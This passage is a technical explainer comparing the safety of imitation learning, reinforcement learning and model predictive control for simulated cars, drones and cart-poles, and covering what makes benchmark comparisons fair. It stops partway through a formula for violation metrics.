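# Comparing the safety of imitation learning, reinforcement learning and model predictive control in simulation

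## What are imitation learning, reinforcement learning and model predictive control, and how does each become unsafe?

Imitation learning, reinforcement learning and model predictive control (MPC) are methods for controlling a machine such as a robot, a drone or a car. Imitation learning trains a controller to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. Reinforcement learning trains one by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. At every step, MPC uses a model of the machine to predict a short stretch of the future, searches for the best sequence of actions within declared limits, applies the first action and then repeats the process. In its basic form, MPC needs no training. Engineers can often use any of the three methods for the same task, but the methods break limits for different reasons. Researchers usually compare their safety in simulation, where a crash harms nobody and a test can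 run thousands of times.

### A car that must stay on a track

Take a car on a race track. Its *state* at step $t$, written $x_t$, consists of its position, heading and speed. The *action* $u_t$ is a steering angle together with a throttle or brake setting. The *dynamics* are the function that produces the next state,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t),$$

where $w_t$ stands for disturbances such as a gust of wind. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule $\pi$ that turns the state, or whatever the sensors report of it, into the next action: $u_t = \pi(x_t)$. Car and policy form a *closed loop*. The action moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next input to the policy. Ordinary prediction lacks this feature, since a wrong answer there has no influence on the next question.

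The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes safety requirements as constraints, $g(x_t, u_t) \le 0$. For the car, $g$ could be the distance from the centre line minus half the width of the track, so a positive value means the car has left the track. A *constraint violation* is a step, or an episode, in which $g$ is positive. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects several definitions of safety, and this usage matches one of them, in which people label states as safe or unsafe and a system counts as safe if it never reaches an unsafe state.

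A car can satisfy the constraint now and still be bound to violate it later. If it is two metres from the outer edge of the track and heading for it at 150 km/h, it is still on the tarmac, but no action can keep it there. Control theorists therefore work with *invariant sets*, which are sets of states within the limits from which some permitted action always keeps the system in the set. A car standing on the track with its brakes on is in such a set, unlike the speeding car.

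### Imitation learning

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, needs only a recording of what the demonstrator observed and did. A supervised-learning algorithm then looks for the policy that disagrees least with the recording:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\,\ell(\pi(x), \pi^*(x))\,\big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator, $d_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of states the demonstrator visits, and $\ell$ measures the disagreement, for instance as the squared difference between two steering angles. The formula has no term for the edge of the track, so the learner gets information about safety only from the demonstrations. A careful driver who never comes within a metre of the edge provides no example of how to get away from it.

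This gap causes the method's characteristic failure. A small steering error moves the car off the demonstrator's line, into states that the recording hardly covers. The policy is less accurate there, so a larger error tends to follow. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this process, usually called *compounding errors*.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical bound on the damage, which goes back to earlier work by two of the three. Suppose that the cloned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability $e$ per step, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, and that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, say 1 for every step off the track. Over $T$ steps, the expected total penalty then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most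 $eT^2$. This is because the chance that a run contains a mistake is at most $eT$, and after a mistake the car may find itself in unfamiliar states and, in the worst case, receive the full penalty on every remaining step, for a total of at most $T$. With $e = 0.0001$ and $T = 100$, the chance of a mistake is at most 0.01 and the resulting penalty is at most 100, so the expected extra penalty is at most 1.

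Ross and colleagues proposed Dataset Aggregation (*DAgger*), an interactive remedy that changes which states the training covers. The demonstrator drives first, and the algorithm trains a policy on the recording. That policy then drives, and the demonstrator supplies the correct action for each state it visited. The algorithm adds these pairs to the earlier data, retrains on the whole set, and repeats the cycle. A policy with error rate $e$ on the states it visits makes $eT$ mistakes per run on average. If each mistake adds at most $\mu$ to the cost, the extra cost is at most $\mu e T$. For $\mu = 1$ and the same numbers as before, this gives 0.01, a hundredth of the figure for cloning.

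The comparison somewhat favours DAgger because it holds $e$ fixed, although cloning achieves its error rate on the demonstrator's states and DAgger has to achieve it on a more varied collection. The full theorem for DAgger also adds a constant that does not grow with $T$. The quantity $\mu$, which measures how hard it would be for the demonstrator to recover from a wrong action, matters more for safety. On a wide straight, a car that has drifted half a metre is back on its line within a few steps, and $\mu$ is small. Beside a drop, one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, so $\mu$ approaches $T$ and the bound returns to 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the demonstrator. Interactive correction thus has a large theoretical advantage where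 mistakes are recoverable, but the mistakes that matter most for safety are often unrecoverable.

Ross and colleagues tested the idea on a task close to the running example, the racing game Super Tux Kart. They used a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point, and counted falls per lap. A human supplied the steering, and the policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, updated five times per second. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger, with one lap of about 1,000 data points per iteration, almost never fell after five iterations and never fell after fifteen. An older interactive method, SMILe, still fell about twice per lap after twenty iterations. The test covered only one track and a kart at fixed speed. DAgger also requires the half-trained policy to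 drive, and fall, while it collects data, which is harmless in a game but could be dangerous in a real vehicle.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth depends in part on the choice of loss. They study the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated action. If the same policy is used at every step, and the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own deterministic one, cloning with this loss falls behind the demonstrator only in proportion to $T$. Querying the demonstrator interactively then gives no further improvement without extra assumptions. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards rescaled to the length of the run, the shortfall did not grow as the runs became longer. The kart experiment met neither of the main conditions, because it used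 squared error and a linear function of a tiny image probably cannot represent a human driver.

A steering angle is continuous, so a cloned policy almost never reproduces it exactly. The probability of "a different action" is therefore close to 1, which makes the classical bounds uninformative. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a harsher result for this case. It constructs systems in which disturbances die out exponentially fast on their own and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. Even in these systems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from the demonstrations alone can have an error in use that exceeds its error on the demonstrator's states by a factor exponential in $T$. The proof uses a pair of systems that cannot be told apart from the demonstrations, where a policy that imitates well destabilises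 one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy. The paper also shows that if the dynamics may be unstable, as those of a sliding car may be, no method restricted to demonstrations avoids the exponential growth in general.

Three approaches can limit compounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations stabilise the system and spread widely enough over the states around the demonstrator's path. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) divide the continuous actions into discrete levels and use the logarithmic loss. The effect of the rounding then grows only polynomially with $T$, given stable dynamics and a smoothness condition on the policy. The third approach, now standard in robotics, is *action chunking*: the policy predicts several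 actions from one observation and executes them all before using another. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) confirm that chunking reduces compounding error. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, they also found that a policy which picks each action from an observation several steps old succeeds at least as often as one that uses chunking. They measured success at handling objects, so their results are weak evidence about collisions. A car at 30 m/s travels 15 metres in half a second, so acting on an image that old is risky.

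### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations and, in its model-free variety, no model of the dynamics. It needs a reward function $r$ and a system on which to try actions, which in robotics is commonly a simulator. The algorithm searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(x_t, u_t)\Big],$$

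where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. In contrast to cloning, the policy trains on the states that its own actions produce, so it has many occasions to practise recoveries. Safety, on the other hand, enters only as far as the designer has put it into the reward. In their overview of methods, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees that model-free reinforcement learning brings with it as "none intrinsic".

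A reward is *misspecified* if it fails to express what the designer wants, and successful training can then produce an unsafe policy. Suppose the car earns 1 point per metre of progress and loses 5 points for every step off the track. At one bend, cutting across the grass takes three steps and gains 20 metres. The car gains 20 points and loses 15, so the best policy under this reward leaves the track on every lap. A penalty of 10 points per step removes this incentive, though a longer shortcut elsewhere may still increase the total reward, and a very large penalty can produce a car that hardly moves. The rules for ending an episode can also encourage unsafe driving. If the car loses a point for every step until it finishes, and an episode ends when it leaves the track, then a policy that cannot yet complete a lap scores best by driving off at once. Discounting can have a similar effect because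 it shrinks later penalties. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 100 points for a crash 200 steps ahead counts for only about 13 points in the current decision.

The constrained version of the problem takes safety out of the reward. Gu and colleagues review the standard formulation, the *constrained Markov decision process*. It adds a cost function $c$, for example 1 for each step off the track and 0 otherwise, and a budget $d$:

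$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r(x_t, u_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(x_t, u_t)\Big] \le d.$$

The designer now states how much violation is acceptable, instead of guessing how many metres of progress a step on the grass is worth. Variants limit the average cost per step, or require the total cost of a run to stay below the budget with a given probability. Choosing the budget $d$ is still a compromise. Gu and colleagues note that a loose cost function may fail to keep the system safe during learning, while a budget of zero can ruin performance. The formula above also limits only the expected cost, so individual runs can still exceed the budget.

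A claim that a method "satisfies the constraint" can refer to the training period or to the period after it, when the finished policy is in use. During training, the algorithm has to try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes a cart left or right to swing up a pole and balance it. With a certain probability, the agent takes a random action instead of the one it currently rates best, and its performance fluctuates and sometimes gets worse before it learns the task. Similar failures in a real car would be accidents, while in simulation they only use up computing time. The finished policy need not repeat them, since an engineer can switch off the random actions.

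A policy that was trained safely is not necessarily safe in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) discusses an earlier method that uses a *safety filter*, which corrects every proposed action before the system executes it. The constraints hold throughout training, but the policy itself does not become safe and still depends on the filter afterwards. For a policy trained entirely in a simulator, usually only the violations in use matter, and these depend on how far the training covered the conditions of use. Designers therefore often vary friction, mass and other simulator parameters between episodes, a practice called *domain randomisation*, in the hope that the policy will tolerate a car whose dynamics differ from any single setting.

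### Model predictive control

MPC starts from a model $\hat{f}$ of the dynamics, a cost $\ell$ (lap time, or distance from a reference line) and the constraints themselves. At every step a solver receives the current state $x_t$ and looks for the next $N$ actions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\quad & \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(\hat{x}_i, u_i) + V(\hat{x}_N)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \hat{x}_0 = x_t,\\
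& \hat{x}_{i+1} = \hat{f}(\hat{x}_i, u_i), \qquad i = 0,\dots,N-1,\\
& g(\hat{x}_i, u_i) \le 0, \qquad i = 0,\dots,N-1,\\
& \hat{x}_N \in S_f.
\end{aligned}
$$

The states with hats are predictions, $V$ estimates the cost beyond the horizon, and $S_f$ is a *terminal set* in which the plan must end. The car executes $u_0$, and the solver plans again from the new state. The edge of the track is now a hard limit, which the plan cannot cross to gain speed. Of the three methods, only MPC has this property in its basic form, which is why it has a reputation for safety. Whether the real car respects the limit depends on several other factors.

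One of them is whether the problem still has a solution at the next step, called *recursive feasibility*. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and must slow to 10 m/s for a hairpin, which takes 50 metres. If the horizon covers one second, the plan reaches only about 30 metres ahead. A plan at full speed therefore satisfies every constraint until the hairpin comes within the horizon, when the car can no longer slow down in time and no feasible plan exists. The terminal set prevents this if it is invariant. Let $S_f$ consist of all states in which the car stands still on the track. Every plan then ends with a safe stop, and after one step the solver can always use the rest of the old plan, extended by one more step at standstill. So if the model is exact, a car that starts with a feasible plan will always have one. However, a car that must be able to stop within one second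 at 8 m/s² cannot exceed 8 m/s. To drive at 30 m/s it needs a horizon of nearly four seconds, which makes the problem much larger to solve. Designers sometimes leave out the terminal set for this reason, and the argument for recursive feasibility then fails unless the horizon is long enough without it.

When no plan satisfies the hard constraints, a solver returns nothing useful, but the car still needs an action. The common solution is to soften the constraints. In the usual form, given by Schoellig and colleagues, the requirement becomes $g(\hat{x}_i, u_i) \le s_i$ with a *slack* $s_i \ge 0$, and the objective gains a penalty $\lambda_1 \lVert s \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert s \rVert_2^2$. In convex problems (roughly, those in which every local optimum is also a global one), a large enough $\lambda_1$ makes the penalty exact, meaning that the softened problem has the same solution as the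 original whenever the original has one, and violations occur only where they are unavoidable. With a smaller $\lambda_1$, the solver accepts some driving on the grass in exchange for a faster lap, as with the misspecified reward above. Two MPC controllers can therefore differ considerably in what they permit.

The solver must also finish in time, which at 50 steps per second means within 20 milliseconds. A linear model with a quadratic cost and linear constraints gives a quadratic programme, a well-understood type of problem that solvers handle quickly. A realistic tyre model makes the problem nonconvex, so the solver may settle on a poor local optimum or fail to find a permitted plan when one exists. If the solver runs out of time, the controller can continue with the previous plan, which is defensible while that plan remains valid, or apply an unfinished solution, which may violate the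 constraints. If the simulator pauses until the solver finishes, these missed deadlines don't affect the simulated results.

The most discussed weakness is *model mismatch*, a difference between $\hat{f}$ and the true dynamics. Optimisation makes its effects worse, because the best plan usually operates at a limit, with no margin for error. Suppose the car in the example plans to brake at 8 m/s² from the last possible point, 50 metres before the hairpin, but the tyres can deliver only 7 m/s². It reaches the hairpin at about 14 m/s instead of the planned 10. Solving again at every step helps with small errors, but here the brakes are already fully on, so a new plan can't make the car brake any harder.

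The standard remedy is to tighten the constraints by a margin that reflects the model's uncertainty. Schoellig and colleagues test this on a simulated car that crosses unknown bumpy ground under a speed limit of 0.6. The controller learns the shape of the ground from measurements, along with a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the predicted speed $v$, and enforces $|v| + \beta\sigma \le 0.6$. With $\beta = 0$ the car exceeded the limit. Raising $\beta$ to 2 reduced the violations but increased the value of the cost function. Adding measurements from ground the data had not covered then lowered that value at the same $\beta$, without violations. The margin is reliable only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate, though, and a companion example shows that wrong structural assumptions can make the learned model biased and overconfident.

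MPC can be guaranteed to keep a car on the track only if all of these conditions hold. The car must start in a state with a feasible plan, and the sensors must measure the state correctly or with a known error. The terminal set must be invariant, and the true dynamics must stay within the error bounds used to tighten the constraints. The track-edge constraints must be hard, or soft with an analysis that rules out violations, and the solver must return a permitted plan in time. If the error bounds hold only with some probability, the guarantee also holds only with some probability.

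This guarantee does not automatically hold for a neural network that clones an MPC. Engineers train such networks because the networks run much faster than the solver and take the same time at every step, so deadlines are no longer a problem. But the network only approximates the MPC's actions, and its errors affect the car like another disturbance. According to Schoellig and colleagues, satisfying the constraints then requires additional measures, such as adding robustness margins that cover the approximation error or projecting the network's output onto the permitted actions.

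## What makes a simulated safety comparison between them fair?

An MPC, a network that clones it and a reinforcement learning policy can all drive the same simulated car round the same track, but differences in how often each leaves the track are hard to attribute to the methods because the controllers start with different advantages. The MPC has equations for the car, the clone has a recording of a competent driver, and the reinforcement learning policy may have had millions of steps of practice in the simulator used for the test. For a fair comparison, researchers have to match the following conditions, or report where they differ: prior knowledge of the dynamics, observations, training data, objective, tuning effort, computing time per action, control frequency, constraints, disturbances and initial states. A method can come out ahead because of a mismatch in any of them.

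### Knowledge, observations and data

Prior knowledge is hard to equalise because MPC needs a model, imitation learning needs an expert, and model-free reinforcement learning needs little more than a reward function. But a reinforcement learning policy trained in the test simulator has sampled the true dynamics millions of times, even if it was never given the equations. If the MPC uses a simplified model, only the MPC has model mismatch, and reinforcement learning may win for that reason alone. If the MPC uses the simulator's own equations, its model is more accurate than any model of a real car could be. *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2019), a study of adaptive cruise control, makes the two methods' prior knowledge more equal by using one vehicle model both to train the policy and to make the MPC's predictions.

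Some methods are given prior knowledge about safety itself. In a simulated two-dimensional navigation task in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, violated constraints in 4.6% of episodes. Adding a safety filter that could consult an oracle about whether an action was safe reduced this to 0.0%. The paper marks the filtered version as not usable because it depends on the oracle. Without that note, a reader would take it for a better learning algorithm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) calls its comparison with two model-free algorithms "not directly fair" because its own method starts with a precomputed backup controller and an invariant set, and they have neither.

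In imitation learning, prior knowledge can be hidden in the demonstrations. *GCImOpt* (2026) used an optimal-control solver to generate 20,000 trajectories for each of two drone tasks, in less than 12 minutes per task on a laptop. A policy that clones these trajectories contains no equations, but the solver needed a full model to produce them. A policy cloned from fifty human demonstrations has far less data and no such model behind it. If a table lists both as "imitation learning", it should also give the number and source of the demonstrations.

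*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025), a study of flight accuracy, provides the clearest measurements of what such mismatches can do. It compared reinforcement learning with a *geometric controller*, a classical control law that computes thrust and torque from explicit formulas for position and orientation errors. This controller does not plan ahead as MPC does, and the study measured tracking errors instead of constraint violations. The study is still useful here because it changed one condition at a time. In the main task, a simulated drone, or in some experiments the tip of its rigid arm, had to follow a curved path. Each result is an average over 1,000 runs.

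| What the two controllers received | Error of reinforcement learning | Error of geometric controller |
|---|---|---|
| Both see the next ten points of the path | 0.12 m | 0.14 m |
| Only reinforcement learning sees them | 0.12 m | 0.32 m |
| Only the geometric controller sees them | 0.41 m | 0.14 m |
| Both optimised and tested with realistic motors | 0.16 m | 0.18 m |
| Both optimised with idealised motors, tested with realistic ones | 0.86 m | 0.23 m |

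The first three rows show the effect of observations. The two controllers have similar errors when they receive the same information, but withholding the upcoming path from one of them more than doubles its error. An experimenter could therefore make either method win clearly by limiting what the other observes. The same problem arises with MPC, which normally receives the reference over its whole horizon, so a learned policy that sees only the current target has less information.

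Sensors can matter even more than the preview of the path. For *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained the same algorithms on either exact state measurements or 64-by-64-pixel camera images. With images, the policies earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the safety limit. On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned anything useful from images. A test that gives the MPC the exact state and the learned policy a camera would therefore largely compare the sensors.

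The last two rows of the table concern training data. With idealised motors, the drone can switch its thrust instantly, and Kunapuli and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to jump between extreme commands, which realistic motors cannot follow. The geometric controller has only eight adjustable numbers, so it had little opportunity to exploit the idealisation. Methods also may not benefit equally from the same data. When the researchers varied the drone's mass, inertia and thrust by up to 40% during optimisation, the learned policy's position error fell slightly, from 0.124 to 0.113 m, while the geometric controller's rose from 0.16 to 0.22 m. The comparison could reveal this real difference between the methods because both had received the same data.

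### Objective and tuning

A fair comparison gives all controllers the same objective and constraints, as far as each can use them, and reports what a method could not use. If an MPC minimises lap time while constrained to stay on the track, but a learned policy is rewarded only for progress, the policy's more frequent departures from the track would mainly reflect this difference in objectives and constraints. Behaviour cloning has no such objective, so the one to compare is the objective its demonstrator followed.

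Tuning effort is less visible. An engineer can tune an MPC's horizon, cost weights, slack penalty and safety margin by hand in an afternoon, or leave an optimiser to search for a week. Kunapuli and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the gains of the geometric controller, with the same reward function that had trained the learned policy. On the drone with an arm, the hand-tuned controller scored 13.49 out of a possible 15, reinforcement learning 13.62 and the automatically tuned controller 13.79. Tuning therefore changed which method scored higher, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers also examined four earlier papers that compared reinforcement learning with a classical controller. All four had optimised only the learned policy for the objective.

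Learned controllers are just as sensitive to tuning. In one CRAX task, an agent has to push a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. Tomilin and colleagues lowered a PPO setting, which limits how far one update may move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. The rewards of three safe reinforcement-learning algorithms rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS, which had previously done better. For several of the algorithms, the safety cost stayed close to its limit under most settings. Tuning therefore affected reward much more than safety in these experiments, but it can still change which method ranks first when safe policies are compared by reward. Reports should give the number of trial runs spent on each method, because "we tuned all baselines" can mean very different amounts of work.

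### Computing time and control frequency

A learned policy does most of its computing before the test, while an MPC does it during the test. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that on a real robot, the solver shares the time before each deadline with state estimation, constraint checks and communication. A simulator that waits for the solver removes this time limit. *Optimization of the Model Predictive Control Update Interval Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) leaves out the time needed to solve the MPC problem, though it calls this time "often significant compared to the sampling time". With unlimited time to solve, an MPC can use a long horizon and a detailed model, and may look safer than any version that could meet the robot's deadlines.

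The average computing time can also mislead, because a single late answer may cause a crash. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control with Applications to Microgrids* (2024), a study of small local power networks, argues that the maximum often matters more when engineers choose hardware. The study replaced part of the solver's work with learned components and tested them from 3,000 random initial states. The longest computing time fell by a factor of 8 to 16, and the solutions cost less than 1% more than the optimum. However, some solutions were infeasible, meaning that they broke the problem's constraints, and a comparison of only speed and cost would have missed this. Components trained by supervised learning came closer to the optimum, while those trained by reinforcement learning produced infeasible solutions less often.

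Control frequency is the number of actions a controller takes per second. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 0.3 metres between actions at 100 Hz and 1.5 metres at 20 Hz, so the controller with the higher frequency can correct a skid earlier, whatever its method. Kunapuli and colleagues avoided this difference by running both controllers at 50 Hz. But matching frequencies is not always right. If an MPC cannot run faster on the intended hardware, the test should keep its low frequency, because that is a property of the method. A frequency that researchers lowered only to finish their simulations sooner is an artefact of the experiment.

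### Constraints, disturbances and initial states

Researchers need to give all controllers the same limits and apply the same standard when judging whether each controller has respected them. In CRAX, a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode stays below 25. If each step outside the permitted region adds 1 to the cost, a policy that spends 24 steps outside in every episode still counts as safe. Every one of those episodes would violate an MPC constraint that requires $g(x_t,u_t) \le 0$ at every step.

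Even with a single standard, the ranking depends on how it combines safety with reward. Tomilin and colleagues ran their algorithms on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 24 combinations. PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that automatically adjusts its penalty for violations, stayed within the limit in 96% of them but had the highest reward among the safe policies in only two. P3O was safe in 71% and had the highest reward among the safe policies in eight. A user who cannot tolerate violations would therefore choose PPO-Lagrangian, even though P3O would rank higher on a leaderboard that counts wins.

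Test disturbances favour whichever method was designed or trained for them. If a designer computes an MPC's safety margin from the exact wind speeds used in the test, the MPC has an unfair advantage over a policy trained in still air. A policy trained with gusts from the test distribution has a similar advantage over an MPC without a safety margin. A good test includes some disturbances that the developers of every method know about in advance and some that no method was designed or trained for.

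Initial states determine how much recovery the task requires. If the test places cars at random, some may start so close to the edge that no action could save them, and these runs lower all the scores without helping to distinguish the methods. Discarding every start from which the MPC finds no plan would favour the MPC, because it removes runs that the MPC would lose. In the experiments of Kunapuli and colleagues, reinforcement learning corrected large initial errors faster, while the geometric controller settled on the path more precisely. Large initial offsets and short episodes therefore favoured the learned policy. The effect was strongest when a drone had to catch a thrown ball. With 0.79 seconds to reach the ball, the learned policy caught 65% and the geometric controller 30%. With 1.99 seconds, the figures were 99% and 97%.

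### safe-control-gym

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, built an open-source benchmark on which classical control, learning-based control and reinforcement learning can compete under shared conditions. It contains three simulated systems. In the *cart-pole*, a force on a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright. The other two are simplified drones, of which one moves only up and down and the other moves in a vertical plane. The planar drone has two thrusts, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and obeys

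$$
\ddot{x} = \frac{\sin\theta\,(T_1+T_2)}{m}, \qquad
\ddot{z} = \frac{\cos\theta\,(T_1+T_2)}{m} - g_0, \qquad
\ddot{\theta} = \frac{(T_2-T_1)\,d}{I_{yy}},
$$

where $x$ and $z$ are its horizontal and vertical position, $\theta$ is its tilt, $m$ its mass, $g_0$ the acceleration due to gravity, $d$ the lever arm of the thrusts and $I_{yy}$ its resistance to rotation. To move sideways it must first tilt, which reduces its lift. The tasks are to stabilise a system at a given state or to make it follow a path such as a circle.

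Several features of the benchmark correspond to the conditions above. The standard objective is a quadratic cost,

$$
J = \frac12\sum_{i=0}^{L} (x_i - x_i^{\mathrm{ref}})^\top Q\,(x_i - x_i^{\mathrm{ref}}) + \frac12\sum_{i=0}^{L-1} (u_i - u_i^{\mathrm{ref}})^\top R\,(u_i - u_i^{\mathrm{ref}}),
$$

in which $x_i$ and $u_i$ now stand for the whole state and input, the superscript "ref" marks their desired values, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ weight the deviations. Reinforcement learning can use $-J$ as its reward, so both sides pursue the same aim. Constraints have the form $c^j(x_i,u_i) \le 0$ for every step $i$ of the episode, with one function $c^j$ per limit. This is the same convention as $g \le 0$ for the car.

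The benchmark can also give model-based controllers *symbolic models*, which are the equations for dynamics, cost and constraints in a form that an optimiser can differentiate. Experimenters can put wrong parameters into these equations, which lets them set and report how accurate a controller's prior knowledge is. The benchmark can randomise the initial state, the masses and the length of the pole. It can also add noise, steps or impulses to the actions and measurements, and push the robot with external forces such as wind. A configuration file stores all these settings, so other researchers can repeat the test.

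In their demonstration, Yuan and colleagues used a learning-based MPC called GP-MPC. It combines a given model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the model's error from data and how uncertain that estimate is. Where the uncertainty is large, GP-MPC tightens the constraints. The researchers gave it a model with parameters overestimated by 150%. On the cart-pole, it still came close to a *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) that had the true parameters. An LQR is a classical controller computed from a linearised model.

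PPO and a second reinforcement-learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated data to match the performance that GP-MPC had before any training. GP-MPC reached its own best performance with about a tenth of the data or less. Yuan and colleagues attribute this mostly to the model GP-MPC started with, even though its parameters were wrong. The result measures how much data a roughly correct set of equations can replace. It gives little reason to expect the same advantage for a system that nobody can describe in equations. Even in the benchmark, GP-MPC's advantage was mainly that it needed less data. After training, PPO and SAC stabilised the cart-pole about as well as GP-MPC, and PPO also matched it on the drone's path.

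The researchers measured the fraction of time that the cart-pole spent violating its constraints. Training reduced this fraction for plain PPO, but not to the level of GP-MPC. PPO with a *safety layer*, which learns an approximation of the constraints and corrects risky actions, reached a similar level to GP-MPC after training but needed many more examples. Plain PPO's weaker result is unsurprising, since the algorithm has no mechanism for constraints and $-J$ contains no term for them. The result reflects the value of giving a controller its limits more than it reflects on trial and error. A second test asked the planar drone to follow a path that lay partly outside the permitted region. GP-MPC kept to the constraints but followed the path less closely, while PPO with the safety layer had difficulty balancing tracking against the constraints. A linear MPC with the overestimated parameters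 met the constraints less well than GP-MPC, so hard limits in the plan were not sufficient when the model was wrong.

The robustness tests changed the length of the pole or added random noise to the actions. RAP, an algorithm that trains a policy against simulated opponents that disturb its actions, coped well with noise on the actions but less well with a changed pole. Domain randomisation of the pole length made PPO more robust. LQR and GP-MPC seemed less affected by the changed pole than model-free reinforcement learning was, but they had no such advantage against noise. The paper calls them "no less resilient" to noise than PPO or RAP, but it probably means "no more resilient", because it contrasts this result with their strength on the changed pole and goes on to explain why GP-MPC may have done badly. It suggests that GP-MPC ran at a lower control frequency, chosen to save computing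 time, which allowed noise to build up between actions. By the distinction drawn above, GP-MPC's poor result could be partly an artefact.

Yuan and colleagues describe their comparisons as "conditional to adequate and careful parameter tuning" and did not try to tune the parameters optimally. They note that larger batches of data made PPO's learning more stable. They meant to show what the software can do, so their results are a weak basis for a general ranking. The benchmark also has no imitation-learning baseline. A later study could add one by cloning the benchmark's MPC, but it would have to disclose that the clone had drawn on the MPC's model through the demonstrations.

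### Benchmarks since 2021

Later benchmarks concentrate on reinforcement learning and have mostly added more complex robots, more varied disturbances and faster simulation. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides tasks for one or several agents, with measured states or camera images as input, and a library of 16 safe reinforcement-learning algorithms. Tomilin and colleagues describe it as the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous actions.

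In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) criticise the dynamics of safe-control-gym as very simple and provide walking robots, arms and drones instead. Their comparison is unusually strict, giving every algorithm the same underlying learning method, network size and training procedure so that only the part responsible for safety differs. They could do this because they compared only model-free methods; an MPC has no network or training procedure to match.

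*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty tasks in which a disturbance can affect the policy's observations, its actions or the environment. The disturbance can be random or adversarial, or it can change the robot, for instance by lengthening its torso. One option uses a large language model to choose misleading observations. Existing algorithms often fell short in demanding tasks even when only one part, such as the observations, was disturbed. This extends the finding from safe-control-gym that training against one kind of disturbance does not protect a policy against another. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes eight tasks with speed limits from Safety-Gymnasium and adds an opponent that tries to make the robot break its constraints or to stop it from finishing its task. The paper's own algorithm learned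 to keep constraint violations near zero under this attack.

CRAX can make comparisons fairer mainly because it is fast enough for researchers to tune every algorithm properly, instead of tuning some more than others. They can also repeat training runs. CRAX runs on a graphics processor, and its peak speed was 25 to 180 times higher than Safety-Gymnasium's on three tasks that they share. Tomilin and colleagues completed their whole evaluation in two weeks and estimate that it would have taken nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium. However, CRAX does not evaluate model-based methods, which Tomilin and colleagues leave to future work.

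Direct comparisons of reinforcement learning with MPC are scattered across studies of single applications. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites examples from power systems, building energy, chemical processes, greenhouses, road traffic and racing. Imitation learning appears more often in automated driving benchmarks, which have their own simulators and definitions of failure.

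## Which measurements reveal critical failures?

Benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning usually count the steps a system spends outside its limits, while driving benchmarks usually count collisions. Both counts can hide serious failures. A controller that briefly crosses a limit in every run can have the same average as one that fails completely in a few runs, and a collision rate counts a nudge at walking pace the same as a crash at 100 km/h. The choice of measure can therefore change which method looks safest, even on the same simulated runs.

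### Counting steps and episodes

Suppose a test consists of $M$ episodes, and episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps. Let $v_{i,t}$ be 1 if the constraint function $g$ is positive at step $t$ of episode $i$, and 0 otherwise. The *episode cost* $C_i = \sum_t v_{i,t}$ is then the number of violating steps, and three common measures follow from it:

$$
\text{mean cost} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i C_i, \qquad
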